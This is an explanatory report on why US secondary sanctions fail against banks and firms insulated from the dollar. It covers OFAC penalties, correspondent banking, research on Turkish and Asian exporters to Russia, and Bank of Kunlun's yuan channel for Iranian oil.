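# Why secondary sanctions fail against actors insulated from US markets and the dollar

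## What are secondary sanctions, and what gives them force?

Secondary sanctions are penalties that the United States imposes on foreigners for dealing with a party it has already sanctioned, even when no American takes part. The penalized bank or company usually loses access to American banks, customers and suppliers. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers most US sanctions, once had explicit authority to impose these penalties in only a few programmes, such as those against Iran. Explicit use of this authority has since become more common, according to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026).

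Primary sanctions, by contrast, bind Americans and cover transactions that involve the United States. OFAC applies them to US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, to everyone inside the country, and to companies incorporated there, including their foreign branches. A few programmes, including the one on Iran, also bind foreign companies that Americans own or control.

If OFAC has blocked a Russian arms maker's property, an American bank that handles a payment for the company violates primary sanctions and faces a penalty under US law. A Turkish bank that handles a payment for it in lira, on behalf of a Turkish customer, falls outside that prohibition, but OFAC can still punish the bank. In June 2024, OFAC warned that any foreign bank risks sanctions if it handles a significant transaction for anyone blocked under Executive Order 14024, which targets harmful Russian activities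 abroad (Mondaq, 2024). The Turkish bank risks losing its access to the United States, which matters to most banks because of the way dollars move.

### A dollar payment between two foreign companies

SCG Plastics, a trading company in Bangkok, sold Iranian-made polyethylene resin to manufacturers in East Asia. The seller, the buyers and the goods were all foreign. The invoices, however, asked for US dollars, payable into the company's accounts in Thailand, and OFAC (2024) found that American banks had processed the payments. The usual route for such a payment can be put together from FFIEC's *Risks Associated with Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, and from the Cleveland Fed's *Cross-Border Payments for Heartland Banks* (2026):

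1. The buyer tells its own bank to pay, and the bank takes the sum from the buyer's account.
2. The buyer's bank and the Thai bank have no relationship that would let them settle directly. Each does have a correspondent account, which under *31 C.F.R. § 561.306* is an account that a US financial institution sets up for a foreign one, to receive its deposits and make payments on its behalf.
3. The buyer's bank sends two messages over Swift, the network that carries payment instructions between banks. One tells the Thai bank whom to pay. The other tells the American bank to cover the payment.
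4. The American bank debits the account of the buyer's bank. If the Thai bank has an account on the same books, the American bank credits it there. If the Thai bank uses a different American bank, the money passes between the two through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs, or through CHIPS, a private clearing system owned by banks.
5. The Thai bank credits SCG Plastics in Bangkok.

The dollars have moved only between accounts in the United States, and the banks that moved them must obey primary sanctions. Swift carries messages, not money, so switching to another messaging network would leave the American banks in the chain. There are exceptions, such as when a foreign bank serves both companies and can shift the balance from one to the other on its own books. But the FFIEC says the intermediaries in cross-border dollar payments of this kind are "generally" US banks.

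Since November 2009, the covering message has had to name the payer and the payee so that the American bank can screen them. SCG Plastics got its payments through by listing the resin's origin as "Middle East" and its loading port as Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates. OFAC counted 467 apparent violations in 2017 and 2018, worth $291 million, and settled for $20 million. The statutory maximum was about $600 million. Although the company was foreign, this was a primary-sanctions case because the offence was causing American banks to process forbidden payments. OFAC noted that a foreign company's sale of foreign goods might not otherwise have broken its rules.

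If the buyers had paid in yuan through banks outside the United States, no American bank would have handled the money. Secondary sanctions cover such payments. Executive Order 13846, according to the Treasury summary reproduced on niepelt.ch, lets the Treasury cut off a foreign bank that has knowingly handled a significant purchase of Iranian petrochemicals since November 2018. An older regulation, printed in CustomsMobile's *CISADA-based sanctions on certain foreign financial institutions*, covers banks that serve Iran's weapons programmes or Revolutionary Guard "in any location or currency".

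Few international banks can easily do without dollars. The dollar made up about 51% of payments by value in May 2026 and the yuan under 3%, according to Swift's *Global Currency Tracker* (2026). In trade finance, the shares were 82.5% and 7%. Swift counts only messages on its own network, and traders avoiding US scrutiny have good reason to use another, so the yuan's true share is probably somewhat higher. The Bank for International Settlements' survey *OTC foreign exchange turnover in April 2025* (2025) found the dollar on one side of 89.2% of currency trades. Dollar clearing is also concentrated among few institutions. The Clearing House's *CHIPS Network Volume and Value Statistics* reports that CHIPS handled about $2.2 trillion a day in early 2026 among 42 participants. To join, a bank needs a regulated presence in the United States.

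### What the penalties take away

Under the Iran regulation, the Treasury can start by letting a foreign bank keep its correspondent accounts under strict conditions, such as a ban on trade finance, a cap on transaction volume, a restriction to personal remittances only, or a requirement that the American bank approve every payment in advance.

The heavier penalty bars US banks from opening or maintaining a correspondent account for the foreign bank. OFAC publishes the names of these banks on its CAPTA List, which its *Sanctions List Service* keeps separate from the main sanctions list. A bank with US business loses its direct means of paying dollars for its customers, and exporters, importers and airlines will take their accounts elsewhere. It may try to send payments through another foreign bank that still has a US account, but the Treasury can try to block that route too. In August 2026,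 during its campaign against Iran's trading partners, the Treasury proposed a ban on Banque Misr UAE under anti-money-laundering law. According to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Escalation Targets Third Countries Supporting Iran Trade* (2026), the rule would also require US banks to take reasonable steps to keep that bank's transactions out of the accounts they hold for other foreign banks.

The same ban takes almost nothing from a bank with no US business, because the bank has no US correspondent account to lose. OpenSanctions' *Correspondent Account or Payable-Through Account Sanctions List* also notes that listing does not freeze a bank's property. In July 2026 the CAPTA List held one company. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* identifies Bank of Kunlun, a Chinese bank that had no US correspondent account to begin with, as subject to the ban.

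There is more than one possible reason the list is so short. In its answer to *What were the criteria for this finding?*, OFAC reported that by 2012 the Treasury had approached more than 120 financial institutions and bank regulators in over 60 countries, and that the overwhelming majority of the institutions changed their practices to protect their US access. That is the Treasury's account of its own success, and the list would also be short if the government were reluctant to punish. A commentary printed with the answer adds that OFAC often skips the ban and goes straight to blocking.

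Full blocking is the most severe penalty. OFAC puts the bank on the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List). Americans must then freeze any of the bank's property they hold and stop dealing with the bank. The bank keeps legal title to the frozen money but cannot withdraw or transfer it. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, the block also covers any company in which blocked persons together own half or more, even if OFAC has not listed it by name. A bank with US business therefore loses access to its American deposits, securities and suppliers, as well as to dollar payments.

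If OFAC blocks a bank that has no US business, there are no US assets to freeze. The bank can still be hurt through its partners, because most programmes let OFAC sanction foreigners who give a blocked person "material support". A bank in Dubai or Frankfurt that has accounts in the US therefore has reason to close the blocked bank's euro or dirham account before OFAC asks. How much the blocked bank loses depends on whether it can find partners that need US access as little as it does.

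Events in Mexico in 2025 give some idea of how fast a bank with US business can fall, although the US measures used anti-money-laundering powers and were not secondary sanctions. In June the U.S. Treasury issued orders barring certain transfers involving CIBanco, with more than $7 billion in assets, Intercam, with more than $4 billion, and the brokerage Vector, over alleged laundering linked to opioid trafficking. Each of the two banks had dollar correspondent services through at least two US institutions, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Many customers reported problems before the orders took effect, according to Mexico News Daily. By late October CIBanco had lost its banking licence and Kapital Bank was buying much of Intercam's business. Craig Timm, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that such an order is "an existential threat the moment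 it becomes public". Some of the damage may have come from the accusation itself, since few depositors want to stay with a bank that the Treasury has tied to drug cartels.

The Entity List, a separate instrument kept by the US Commerce Department, restricts goods and technology, not money. A foreign party on the list needs a licence to receive controlled US goods and technology. A listed company may still hold dollars, and the listing does not require its bank to close its account. The listing hurts companies that depend on American chips, machine tools or software. This can include a company that sells nothing in the United States and never handles a dollar, if it uses American equipment.

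### Who has little to lose

Since the penalty is exclusion, its force depends on how much the target has to lose. The blogger JP Koning, whose argument niepelt.ch summarises, compared the 2010–2015 Iran sanctions to the exclusivity agreement that a large retailer imposes on a manufacturer. Foreign banks could keep their accounts at American banks only if they did not serve Iran. A typical European bank earned far more from dollar payments than it could from Iranian customers, so it dropped the Iranians.

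Some actors stand to gain more from sanctioned trade than they would lose from the penalty. In this report, an insulated actor is a person, company or bank that would lose little or nothing if cut off from US markets and the dollar. The term also covers those that have plenty to lose but can shield it from the penalty, either by putting the sanctioned trade in a separate company or by being too important to punish.

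The simplest case is a bank with no US exposure. Koning imagined a European "bank X" that has no American correspondent account and takes payment for Iranian oil in euros. The Treasury's threat to cut it off from US correspondent banking "packs no punch". But bank X still has to receive money from other banks, and at least one of them, bank Y, will have an American account. Bank X's ability to stay in business therefore depends on whether the Treasury will act against bank Y, and on bank X's own government. In Koning's account, Iran could not use such a bank between 2010 and 2015 because Europe sided with Washington, imposed its own sanctions, and cut the bank off from Swift and from Target2, the euro area's system for large payments.

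A business group with American revenue can protect it by giving the sanctioned trade to a separate company that has none. Under Koning's scheme, a single "sanctions-remote" bank would take all the Iranian business so that no other bank in Europe had to handle it. A bank used in this way is a sacrificial bank. The 50 Percent Rule makes this separation easier because when OFAC blocks a company, the rule also blocks any subsidiary it owns by half or more, but not its parent. The Treasury can pursue the parent separately. Executive Order 13846 allows penalties on an owner of a company found to have knowingly made significant purchases of Iranian oil or petrochemicals, but only if the owner knew of the trade. The separation therefore protects the owner as long as the Treasury cannot show that knowledge or chooses not to.

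Other institutions have so much exposure that Washington hesitates to act, because the damage would spread to American banks and allies. Koning followed the chain from bank X to the European Central Bank, since the payments would pass through Target2, and dismissed the idea of freezing its president's American assets as too "unhinged" to consider. That is one writer's judgement of an extreme case, and a 2018 episode complicates it. A state-owned Iranian trade bank in Hamburg asked the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, for more than €300 million in cash, and the United States pressed the German government to stop the withdrawal. The Bundesbank then rewrote its terms of business so that it could refuse, and gave as one possible ground the threatened loss of important relationships with foreign central banks and financial institutions. Although Washington would have found it very hard to punish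 the Bundesbank, the Bundesbank had too much at stake to take the risk.

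## When does the threat of losing US access fail?

A bank that considers taking sanctioned business has to weigh a fairly certain profit against an uncertain but possibly much larger loss. A simple rule can illustrate the choice, though real banks do not publish such calculations and few could put exact numbers on them. A firm takes the business if

G > p(L + K − S)

- G is the profit from the sanctioned business.
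- p is the chance that the United States will sanction the firm for it.
- L is what the firm would lose of its own US business.
- K is what its owner or affiliates would lose.
- S is the part of the loss that its own state would make good.

Suppose doing business with a sanctioned party would earn a bank $20 million and carry a 5% chance of punishment. A bank with $2 billion of US business to lose has an expected loss of $100 million, so it refuses. A bank with $1 million to lose has an expected loss of only $50,000, so it accepts. But if that small bank has an owner who would lose $1 billion, the expected loss rises to about $50 million and the bank refuses, even though its own US business hasn't changed.

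With these numbers, the threat deters only banks that would lose more than $400 million, the profit divided by the probability of punishment. To bring the first bank below that line, a government would have to promise more than $1.6 billion in compensation for a $20 million deal. The small bank without an exposed owner would accept the deal even if punishment were certain, because it would lose $1 million to earn $20 million. Better detection and quicker designations raise p, but they cannot deter this bank.

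The probability of being sanctioned also depends on the firm's size. Punishing a very large bank would hurt the American banks and companies that deal with it, so Washington may hesitate. Suppose such a bank has $20 billion at stake but only one chance in 2,000 of being sanctioned. Its expected loss is $10 million, and it accepts the risk. Mid-sized firms are then the easiest to deter, because they have a lot to lose and Washington can punish them without hurting Americans much.

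The rule treats a small chance of ruin as no worse than a certain loss of the same average size. Most bank managers would consider the chance of ruin worse, especially after seeing how quickly CIBanco collapsed in Mexico, so banks probably refuse more often than the rule predicts. L can also change. *Crime and Punishment* (Mamonov, Pestova and Ongena, 2023) studies Russian banks between 2014 and 2019, when Western governments imposed financial sanctions in stages. Banks that had reason to expect sanctions could adjust their foreign and domestic exposures in advance. A bank that does this has less to lose when the penalty arrives.

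### Where the leverage comes from

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why L is large for so many firms. Networks that carry money and information tend to grow unevenly, with most connections running through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over the hubs, and domestic institutions able to use it, can watch what passes through them, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

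The threat of being cut off (the chokepoint) gives a foreign bank something to lose, and US monitoring of payments (the panopticon) raises its chance of getting caught. A trader who switches to yuan and uses a small bank with no American account weakens both, because the bank has less at stake and US officials see less of the payment. Farrell and Newman also stressed that market size alone does not give the United States this power. In their account, Washington needs its allies' agreement to cut a country off from financial messaging.

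*Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* (Matvos and Neiman, 2026) measures the hubs using data on correspondent relationships. Among banks in emerging and developing economies that list any correspondents, 90% have one for dollars and 34% have one for yuan, according to a summary by BFI, an economics institute at the University of Chicago. Ten banks account for 77% of the dollar network's centrality, a measure of how much of the network runs through them.

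The power that comes from such concentration may be fragile. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) modelled a dominant state that threatens to withdraw trade or finance. The state's power grows disproportionately as it nears control of the whole supply of something others need, so even a modest alternative can make a country considerably more secure. Clayton and colleagues estimated that US power rests on financial services and Chinese power on manufacturing. They also found that a dominant state can gain by committing to limit its coercion, because other countries then have less reason to build alternatives.

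McDowell (2023), in *Bucking the Buck*, raised a similar worry about the dollar, pointing to how major US rivals were adapting to financial pressure. So far, the shift appears concentrated in heavily sanctioned countries. Matvos and Neiman found that the yuan became a much more common route for payments from these countries between 2021 and 2025. Elsewhere, the share of cross-border bank connections for which the yuan offered the shortest route rose by only about one percentage point. Correspondent links are only one measure of the dollar's standing and may change slowly, but a general flight from the dollar would probably have shown up in them by now.

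Sanctions often work better as a threat, McDowell advises in the Maxwell School's *McDowell Weighs In on Washington’s Weaponization of the US Dollar*. The political scientist Daniel Drezner used game theory to make a related point in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003). A target that would rather concede than bear the penalty has every reason to concede before the penalty comes, so most successful coercion should end with a threat that nobody carries out. This makes it hard to judge secondary sanctions by the banks that OFAC has punished, because they are disproportionately the ones that the threat failed to deter, and the banks that quietly closed their Iranian accounts don't appear on any list.

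Threats can also fail because another government wants them to. Bryan Early wrote in *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Cato Unbound, 2014) that sanctions rarely succeed when the target gets significant support from third countries. His *Introduction for Busted Sanctions* distinguishes trade for profit from aid given for political reasons, such as the Soviet Union's support for Cuba. In the rule, support through trade depends on G. A government that gives political aid has shown that it will bear losses for the sanctioned party, and it may also be willing to cover its own banks' losses.

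Early's *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies* examined 77 sanctions cases from 1950 to 1990 and found that close allies of the sanctioning state were more likely than other countries to trade with the target. Perhaps allies expected Washington to forgive them. But those cases came before the modern use of bank penalties. When the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, European companies abandoned their Iranian business to protect their access to dollars, even though the European Union had stayed in the agreement (KSE 2025). The EU then set up INSTEX, a payment channel meant to let legitimate trade continue, but it did not succeed. INSTEX gave companies a way to be paid but did not replace the American business they stood to lose.

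### Exporters in countries that did not join the sanctions

The war in Ukraine gave economists a better test, because firms in the same country, selling the same goods, had very different amounts to lose. Turkey did not join the sanctions on Russia, and its exporters suddenly had an opening there when Western firms left. *Trading around Geopolitics* (Corsetti, Demir and Javorcik, 2026) uses Turkish customs records from January 2021 to December 2023, with about 14.4 million monthly observations by firm, product and destination. It finds that after the February 2022 invasion, exports to Russia rose by about 33% relative to exports to other countries. The rise was about 39% for goods under Western sanctions and about 20% for other goods.

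Turkish affiliates of Western multinationals, defined as firms at least 10% owned by a European or American company, responded much less. The estimates imply that European-owned affiliates raised their exports to Russia by about 22%, compared with 35% for firms without Western owners. US-owned affiliates cut theirs by roughly 72%, though the sample included few of them. The gap between Western affiliates and other firms remained after Corsetti and colleagues controlled for firm size and prewar sales to the West. This supports counting K separately from L, since a Turkish company with modest Western sales may still have an owner with a lot to lose.

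Corsetti and colleagues put the affiliates' lost sales at about $230 million a year. Fear of US penalties explains only part of that loss. The affiliates also limited sales of goods that no government had sanctioned, which suggests that their owners worried about reputation. Some parent companies also had to follow their own governments' rules.

Other Turkish firms more than filled the gap. Over 8,000 firms without Western owners began exporting to Russia after the invasion, adding about $2.8 billion a year. Existing exporters in this group added another $1.3 billion, and those that stopped exporting to Russia reduced the total by $0.8 billion.

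Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *To Comply or Not to Comply*, found much the same division in India, Pakistan, Vietnam and Mexico, using transaction-level shipping records. They compared exports of goods under Western sanctions with exports of other goods, and grouped firms by where they were headquartered. Multinationals from sanctioning countries reduced their exports of sanctioned goods to Russia by 34% relative to other goods. Domestic firms increased theirs by 36%, and multinationals from non-sanctioning countries by 6%. The results held when they used older export controls on countries such as Iran and North Korea to predict which goods the West would ban, which they did to check that Russia's own demand had not determined the list.

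Domestic firms that sold more to sanctioning countries cut their exports of sanctioned goods to Russia, as expected if they feared losing customers. But those that bought more of their inputs from sanctioning countries sold more of these goods to Russia, even though export controls put their supplies at risk. Li and colleagues attributed the difference to proxies. A firm that loses its American supplier can have another company buy the parts, but it is harder to find a proxy for an American customer base. Much of the trade did not involve local production, since 69% of the domestic firms' increase came from firms that imported sanctioned goods from the West and exported the same products to Russia in the same quarter.

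The sanctions still reduced Russia's trade substantially. In *Trade Sanctions*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) used ban records and Russian customs data to find that imports of a banned product from a country that had banned it fell by 55%. That figure excludes replacements from elsewhere. Scheckenhofer (2025) found that the relative likelihood of exporting military goods to Russia rose by 20 percentage points in countries friendly to Russia, compared with neutral ones.

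### Banks after December 2023

The Turkish data stop just as the US government turned to foreign banks. On 22 December 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which threatened these banks with sanctions over business connected to Russia's military-industrial base. According to Debevoise's *Executive Order Creates New Secondary Sanctions Risks for Non-U.S. Financial Institutions* (2024), the order also covered indirect involvement, such as facilitating a customer's dealings.

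Large Chinese banks reacted within months. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 20/2024* (2024), from the Bank of Finland, cited media reports that Bank of China, China Construction Bank and ICBC were refusing payments from sanctioned Russian firms. Banks had begun demanding extensive paperwork from buyers and sellers, and many had also stopped accepting some payments in yuan, apparently to protect their dollar business elsewhere. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that Chinese exports to Russia were nearly 16% lower in March 2024 than a year earlier, their first fall since the invasion.

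Washington has spared the largest Chinese banks, yet they were among the first to pull back, which is evidence against the idea that giants can ignore the threat. According to RBC-Ukraine, the four largest had also complied with earlier US sanctions on Iran and North Korea to keep their access to dollar clearing. The illustration suggests why, since a bank with $20 billion at stake and $20 million to gain should refuse as soon as it puts the chance of punishment above one in a thousand, and few boards would be sure the risk was lower.

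Russian trade as a whole proved more resilient than the March figure suggested. Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński reported in *Russia's weak spot* that Russian imports fell by about 8% in the first eight months of 2024 from a year earlier, and exports by just over 1%. Neither comparison has a control group, so the bank order may not account for all of the fall. IntelliNews' *US financial sanctions on Russia are working* relayed a finding that small and medium-sized Russian firms suffered most, while large Russian and Chinese companies found new ways to pay after interruptions of a few months.

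Matvos and Neiman's data cover banks that Western governments sanctioned between 2021 and 2025, many of them Russian. Among sanctioned banks reporting at least one correspondent, the share with a dollar correspondent fell from 87% before designation to 28% after it, according to BFI. The share with a euro correspondent fell from 85% to 22%. American, European and Asian banks dropped them, and they also lost correspondents in yuan. Banks that kept some access to dollars typically needed a chain of intermediaries about a third longer to reach banks in their main trading partners. The United States, the EU and Britain often sanctioned the same banks, so fear of US secondary sanctions explains only part of these losses.

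In Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar and Russia, even banks that no one had sanctioned lost dollar, euro and pound connections, when they might have been expected to pick up their listed rivals' dollar business. Matvos and Neiman attributed this to "de-risking", in which foreign banks drop customers in a suspect country because checking them costs too much or because the customers may be sanctioned next. The unlisted banks turned increasingly to the yuan. In 2021 the dollar or euro offered the shortest payment route from Belarusian banks to more than 80% of foreign institutions. By 2025 that share was below half, and the yuan's had grown from almost nothing to about 20%.

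### Business moves to firms that are harder to deter

When the threat deters only some firms, it shifts business to the others. Suppose ten banks each handle some Russian trade, nine with more than $400 million at stake in the US and one with almost nothing. The nine leave, and their customers move to the tenth. Some of the trade disappears, but repeating the threat will achieve little because the remaining bank has almost no US business to lose.

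Something like this happened after December 2023. The Moscow Times (2024), citing Reuters, described a new arrangement for sending payments through smaller regional banks near the Russian-Chinese border, which were less likely to attract American attention. The Turkish newcomers and the domestic exporters in India and Vietnam are other examples, although many of them probably entered for the profit without thinking much about sanctions. Sorting also makes the business more attractive to the firms that remain, which raises G in the rule. Corsetti and colleagues found that continuing Turkish exporters raised their prices in Russia, which they attributed largely to competitors leaving.

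The usual reply is that such specialists are few, costly and small. A bank with no US business generally has few partners, and even Bank of Kunlun pulled back from Iranian business in 2018. Russian importers have had to pay fees to get money through, and they also pay more for the goods. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, relaying a Bank of Finland study, reported that the export prices of goods shipped from China to Russia rose by 87% on average between 2021 and 2024, while prices for similar goods sent elsewhere rose by 9%. After an 87% rise, a fixed budget buys a little over half of what it did before. Funke and Wende (2025) also found, in simulations using a three-country trade model that allows for evasion, that targeted secondary sanctions significantly impeded Russia's imports of critical technology. That result depends on how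 well the model captures the workarounds.

The reply is stronger for banks than for traders. More than 8,000 new Turkish exporters is hardly a small number. A trading company needs little more than a supplier and a customer, while a bank needs a licence, capital and other banks willing to deal with it.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger offered one explanation for this difference in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026). They modelled an activity that becomes less profitable for each firm as others abandon it. The United States can then press firms one at a time, and each departure weakens the position of the rest. Payment networks plausibly work like this, because a bank is little use to customers if other banks will not take its transfers. Selling goods to Russia has the opposite effect, since each departing exporter leaves more of the market to those who stay. Clayton and colleagues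 noted that American power would shrink in such a case.

Their model also addresses the problem that sorting creates, where the United States has power over one set of firms but wants to change the behaviour of another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country has two industries. The first earns $100 million from American inputs and does nothing that Washington objects to. The second earns $10 million from American inputs and $60 million from a trade that Washington wants to stop. Leaving aside any effect of one firm on another, a threat to the second industry could make it give up at most $10 million of that trade. But if Washington threatens to cut off both industries, the country's government has to choose between $110 million from American inputs and $60 million from the trade, so it has reason to order the second industry to stop.

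This works only if the government can direct its own firms, which the model assumes, and if the country is too small to respond effectively. Russia can also make offers, and large buyers can use each side's offer to seek a better one from the other. *Bystander on the Fence* (2026) models this contest over Russian oil, treating India and China as a single undecided country. In that model, moderate sanctions become impossible to achieve when both sides can bid for the country's cooperation.

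## How do banks with no US business keep sanctioned trade going?

Bank of Kunlun is the best-known sacrificial bank. It began in 2002 as a credit cooperative in Karamay, an oil town in China's far west, and became a city commercial bank in 2006, according to *2026 半年度报告* (2026), the half-year report of its controlling company, CNPC Capital. CNPC Capital is the listed financial arm of China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC), a state oil group. CNPC became the bank's main shareholder in 2009 to expand its oil financing, Reuters reported in an article that The Algemeiner carried in October 2018. By then CNPC Capital owned 77.09% of the bank.

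In the early 2010s, Beijing chose Kunlun as its main bank for paying Iran for oil, so that other Chinese banks would not risk Western penalties. At the end of 2017, Kunlun had 317.5 billion yuan ($46 billion) of assets and nearly 30,000 corporate clients, mostly state-owned enterprises and oil companies. Most of its transactions were in yuan and euros. It advertised a service called Yi Lu Tong, or "Iran Connect".

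On 31 July 2012, the US Treasury sanctioned Kunlun Bank, accusing it of providing services worth hundreds of millions of dollars to more than six Iranian banks that Washington had designated over weapons programmes or terrorism (*Treasury Sanctions Kunlun Bank in China and Elaf Bank in Iraq*, 2012). The Treasury said Kunlun had held accounts for these banks, made transfers and paid their letters of credit, which are promises by a bank to pay a seller who presents the right shipping papers. It said Kunlun had made hundreds of payments, totalling roughly $100 million, from the accounts of Bank Tejarat after the United States and the European Union designated Tejarat in January 2012. Kunlun had also made at least one payment for an affiliate of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, under a letter of credit that Tejarat had opened.

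American banks had ten days to close any correspondent accounts they held for Kunlun, but Kunlun had none. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Expands US Extraterritorial Sanctions on Iran's Petroleum Sales* explained that the banks did not have to freeze Kunlun's assets or reject transactions involving it, though regulators expected them to take extra care. The ban could still have hurt Kunlun through its partners. The law firm White & Case warned that foreign banks might face sanctions if they knowingly helped Iranian banks carry out significant transactions by continuing to deal with Kunlun.

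On the same day, the Treasury imposed the same penalty on Elaf Islamic Bank, a private Iraqi bank that had done tens of millions of dollars of business with a designated Iranian bank. OFAC removed Elaf from the list in May 2013, according to *OFAC Iran FAQ 207*, but Kunlun is still on it after more than fourteen years. Elaf presumably wanted its access back more than Kunlun did, although OFAC may have had other reasons to treat them differently.

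### How oil money turns into Chinese goods

The payments to SCG Plastics in Bangkok passed through American banks because the company asked for dollars. Kunlun could avoid those banks by keeping both halves of the trade in yuan, on accounts in China. The Treasury's list of services and press accounts of the trade suggest a sequence like this:

1. A Chinese refiner buys Iranian oil and pays yuan into an account that an Iranian bank has at Kunlun.
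2. An importer in Iran orders machinery from a factory in China and pays an Iranian bank for it in rials.
3. The Iranian bank opens a letter of credit in the factory's favour, or simply sends Kunlun a payment order.
4. Kunlun takes the yuan out of the Iranian bank's account and pays the factory through the factory's own bank in China.

Oil and machinery cross the border, but the yuan used to pay for them stay in China. No American bank handles any part of the payment, and nobody needs to buy dollars.

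The arrangement works best when trade is roughly balanced. In 2014, a record year, China imported $27.5 billion of goods from Iran, most of it oil, and exported $24.3 billion, according to customs figures quoted by Reuters. If all of that trade had gone through accounts like these, Iran would have ended the year with $3.2 billion in unspent yuan. In 2016 China exported more than it imported, $16.4 billion against $14.8 billion, so Iran would have had nothing left over. Iran could not easily spend a surplus in a third country, because it would first have to find a supplier willing to take yuan or someone willing to exchange them.

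The United States had itself tried to trap Iran's money in this way. From 2013, US law pushed countries that still bought Iranian oil to keep the proceeds in accounts in their own countries, where Iran could spend them only on local goods. A yuan account at Kunlun therefore gave Iran a way to be paid, but much of the money could buy only what China was willing to sell. Koning (2024), in *The intensifying effort to isolate Russia's banks*, proposed the same US rule for Russian oil money.

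The yuan channel has reduced Iran's need for dollars, but exchanging yuan for more useful currencies is expensive. *The Hormuz Conflict and the Limits of Renminbi Internationalization* (Greene, 2026) cites reports that Iran's roundabout efforts to obtain dollars and euros have cost as much as 30 to 50% of the oil's market price. US government data suggest that billions of dollars in illicit Iranian oil transactions passed through dollar correspondent accounts in 2024. VOA's *U.S. Tightens Financial Noose on Iran*, an editorial presenting the US government's view, describes Iranian exchange houses as critical to converting the yuan.

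### Why Kunlun stopped in 2018

Having no US business did not make Kunlun immune when the Trump administration brought back sanctions on Iran in 2018. The bank quietly suspended euro payments from Iran in late August. In October it told clients that it would stop accepting yuan payments from 1 November, four days before the US sanctions on Iran's oil and finance took effect. Reuters, citing four people familiar with the matter, could not establish whether the halt also covered China's own payments for oil. An executive at a company that had sold electronic components to Iran said the halt basically meant that Iran would have to stop importing from China.

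Kunlun began handling Iranian money again in December, after a pause of about two months that had created a backlog of some $2 billion, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Policy Change at China's Bank of Kunlun Cuts Iran Sanctions Lifeline*. An Iranian bank told its customers that Kunlun would now process payments only for "humanitarian and non-sanctioned goods and services", and two companies with accounts at Kunlun confirmed the change. Iran's car, shipping, petrochemical and steel industries could no longer use Kunlun for payments. The new terms were to last until the end of April 2019, when a US waiver that allowed China to import some Iranian oil would expire.

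Kunlun may have had little choice about suspending euro payments, which normally pass through European banks. Most of those banks had US business to protect and were already leaving Iran. The yuan halt is harder to explain, because Kunlun could make those payments without help from a foreign bank.

Pedram Soltani, then a deputy president of Iran's chamber of commerce, thought CNPC wanted to protect its interests in the US market. CNPC Capital's accounts give some idea of the group's exposure to foreign finance, although they date from eight years later. In June 2026 its finance company in Hong Kong, which serves CNPC's businesses outside China, had 209 billion yuan of assets and a credit rating from the American agency Moody's. CNPC Capital and its subsidiaries also held about 6 billion yuan in a US dollar money-market fund. The group could lose access to holdings like these if Washington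 blocked it. In the decision rule, the loss to Kunlun's owner (K) was therefore not close to zero, even though Kunlun's own loss (L) was.

However, CNPC already controlled Kunlun in 2012, when the bank kept serving Iran, so its owner's exposure cannot by itself explain the change. CNPC probably thought in 2018 that the United States had become more likely to act. Soltani mentioned the arrest of Meng Wanzhou, chief financial officer of the Chinese technology company Huawei. Canada detained her on 1 December at Washington's request, in a case about business with Iran. This was a month after the halt and could not have caused it, but it may have made Kunlun more careful about what it resumed.

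Kunlun also still risked full blocking, which might have led other Chinese banks to stop accepting its transfers and hurt customers with no ties to Iran. Bourse & Bazaar noted that Kunlun was focusing more on consumer banking, which may have made it less willing to take this risk. If Kunlun feared full blocking and was unsure which payments would trigger it, that would explain why it first refused all Iranian payments and only later accepted the permitted ones.

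Beijing may also have told Kunlun to stop, since it had given the bank the Iranian business. State refiners cut their purchases of Iranian oil in October, the same month Kunlun warned its clients, which looks coordinated. In July, Premier Li Keqiang had told European leaders that China would "not act unilaterally" against US secondary sanctions, according to a leaked European summary. The oil waiver also gave Beijing a reason for caution. While it lasted, China could import some Iranian oil without defying Washington, and a Chinese state bank might have endangered the waiver by openly paying for Iranian steel or petrochemicals.

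These explanations are hard to separate because the Chinese state owns CNPC, and CNPC controls the bank. Kunlun did not answer Reuters' questions, and a CNPC spokesman declined to comment. Most plausibly, the owner and the government both had something to lose and thought the risk had risen. The episode suggests that a bank's lack of US business gives it little protection when the people who control it still want good relations with Washington.

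Kunlun's retreat did not end trade between China and Iran. Soltani expected companies to fall back on smaller payments through a network of exchange shops, as they had under earlier sanctions. Many Iranian traders already had offices in China, which made such payments easier there than elsewhere.

### What Kunlun has done since

There is little public evidence that Kunlun has paid for Iran's oil since 2018, and some of it repeats older information. Writers still often describe Kunlun as the bank that handles these payments.

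In a June 2024 post, Koning repeated a claim by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that Kunlun was one of the main channels through which China's small independent refineries bought Iranian oil. The post also mentioned the "Iran Connect" service, which Reuters had described in 2018 based on an annual report from before the halt.

NDTV's *Mystery Bank In Beijing Behind China's Silence On The US-Iran Conflict?* appeared in 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. It relied on the founder of an investment firm, who said that China had been buying roughly $1.5 billion of Iranian oil a month and paying in yuan. Reuters had given the same figure for purchases up to September 2018. The figure also fits poorly with a second investment manager's estimate in the NDTV article, of 1.3 million barrels a day at a discount of about $10. With oil then near $70, that would come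 to more than $2.3 billion a month.

In August 2026, IntelliNews' *China vows to keep trading with Iran* reported that refiners often paid in yuan through small Chinese banks under US sanctions. These banks are hard to identify. Kunlun was the only bank on OFAC's correspondent-account list in July, although others could be under different US penalties.

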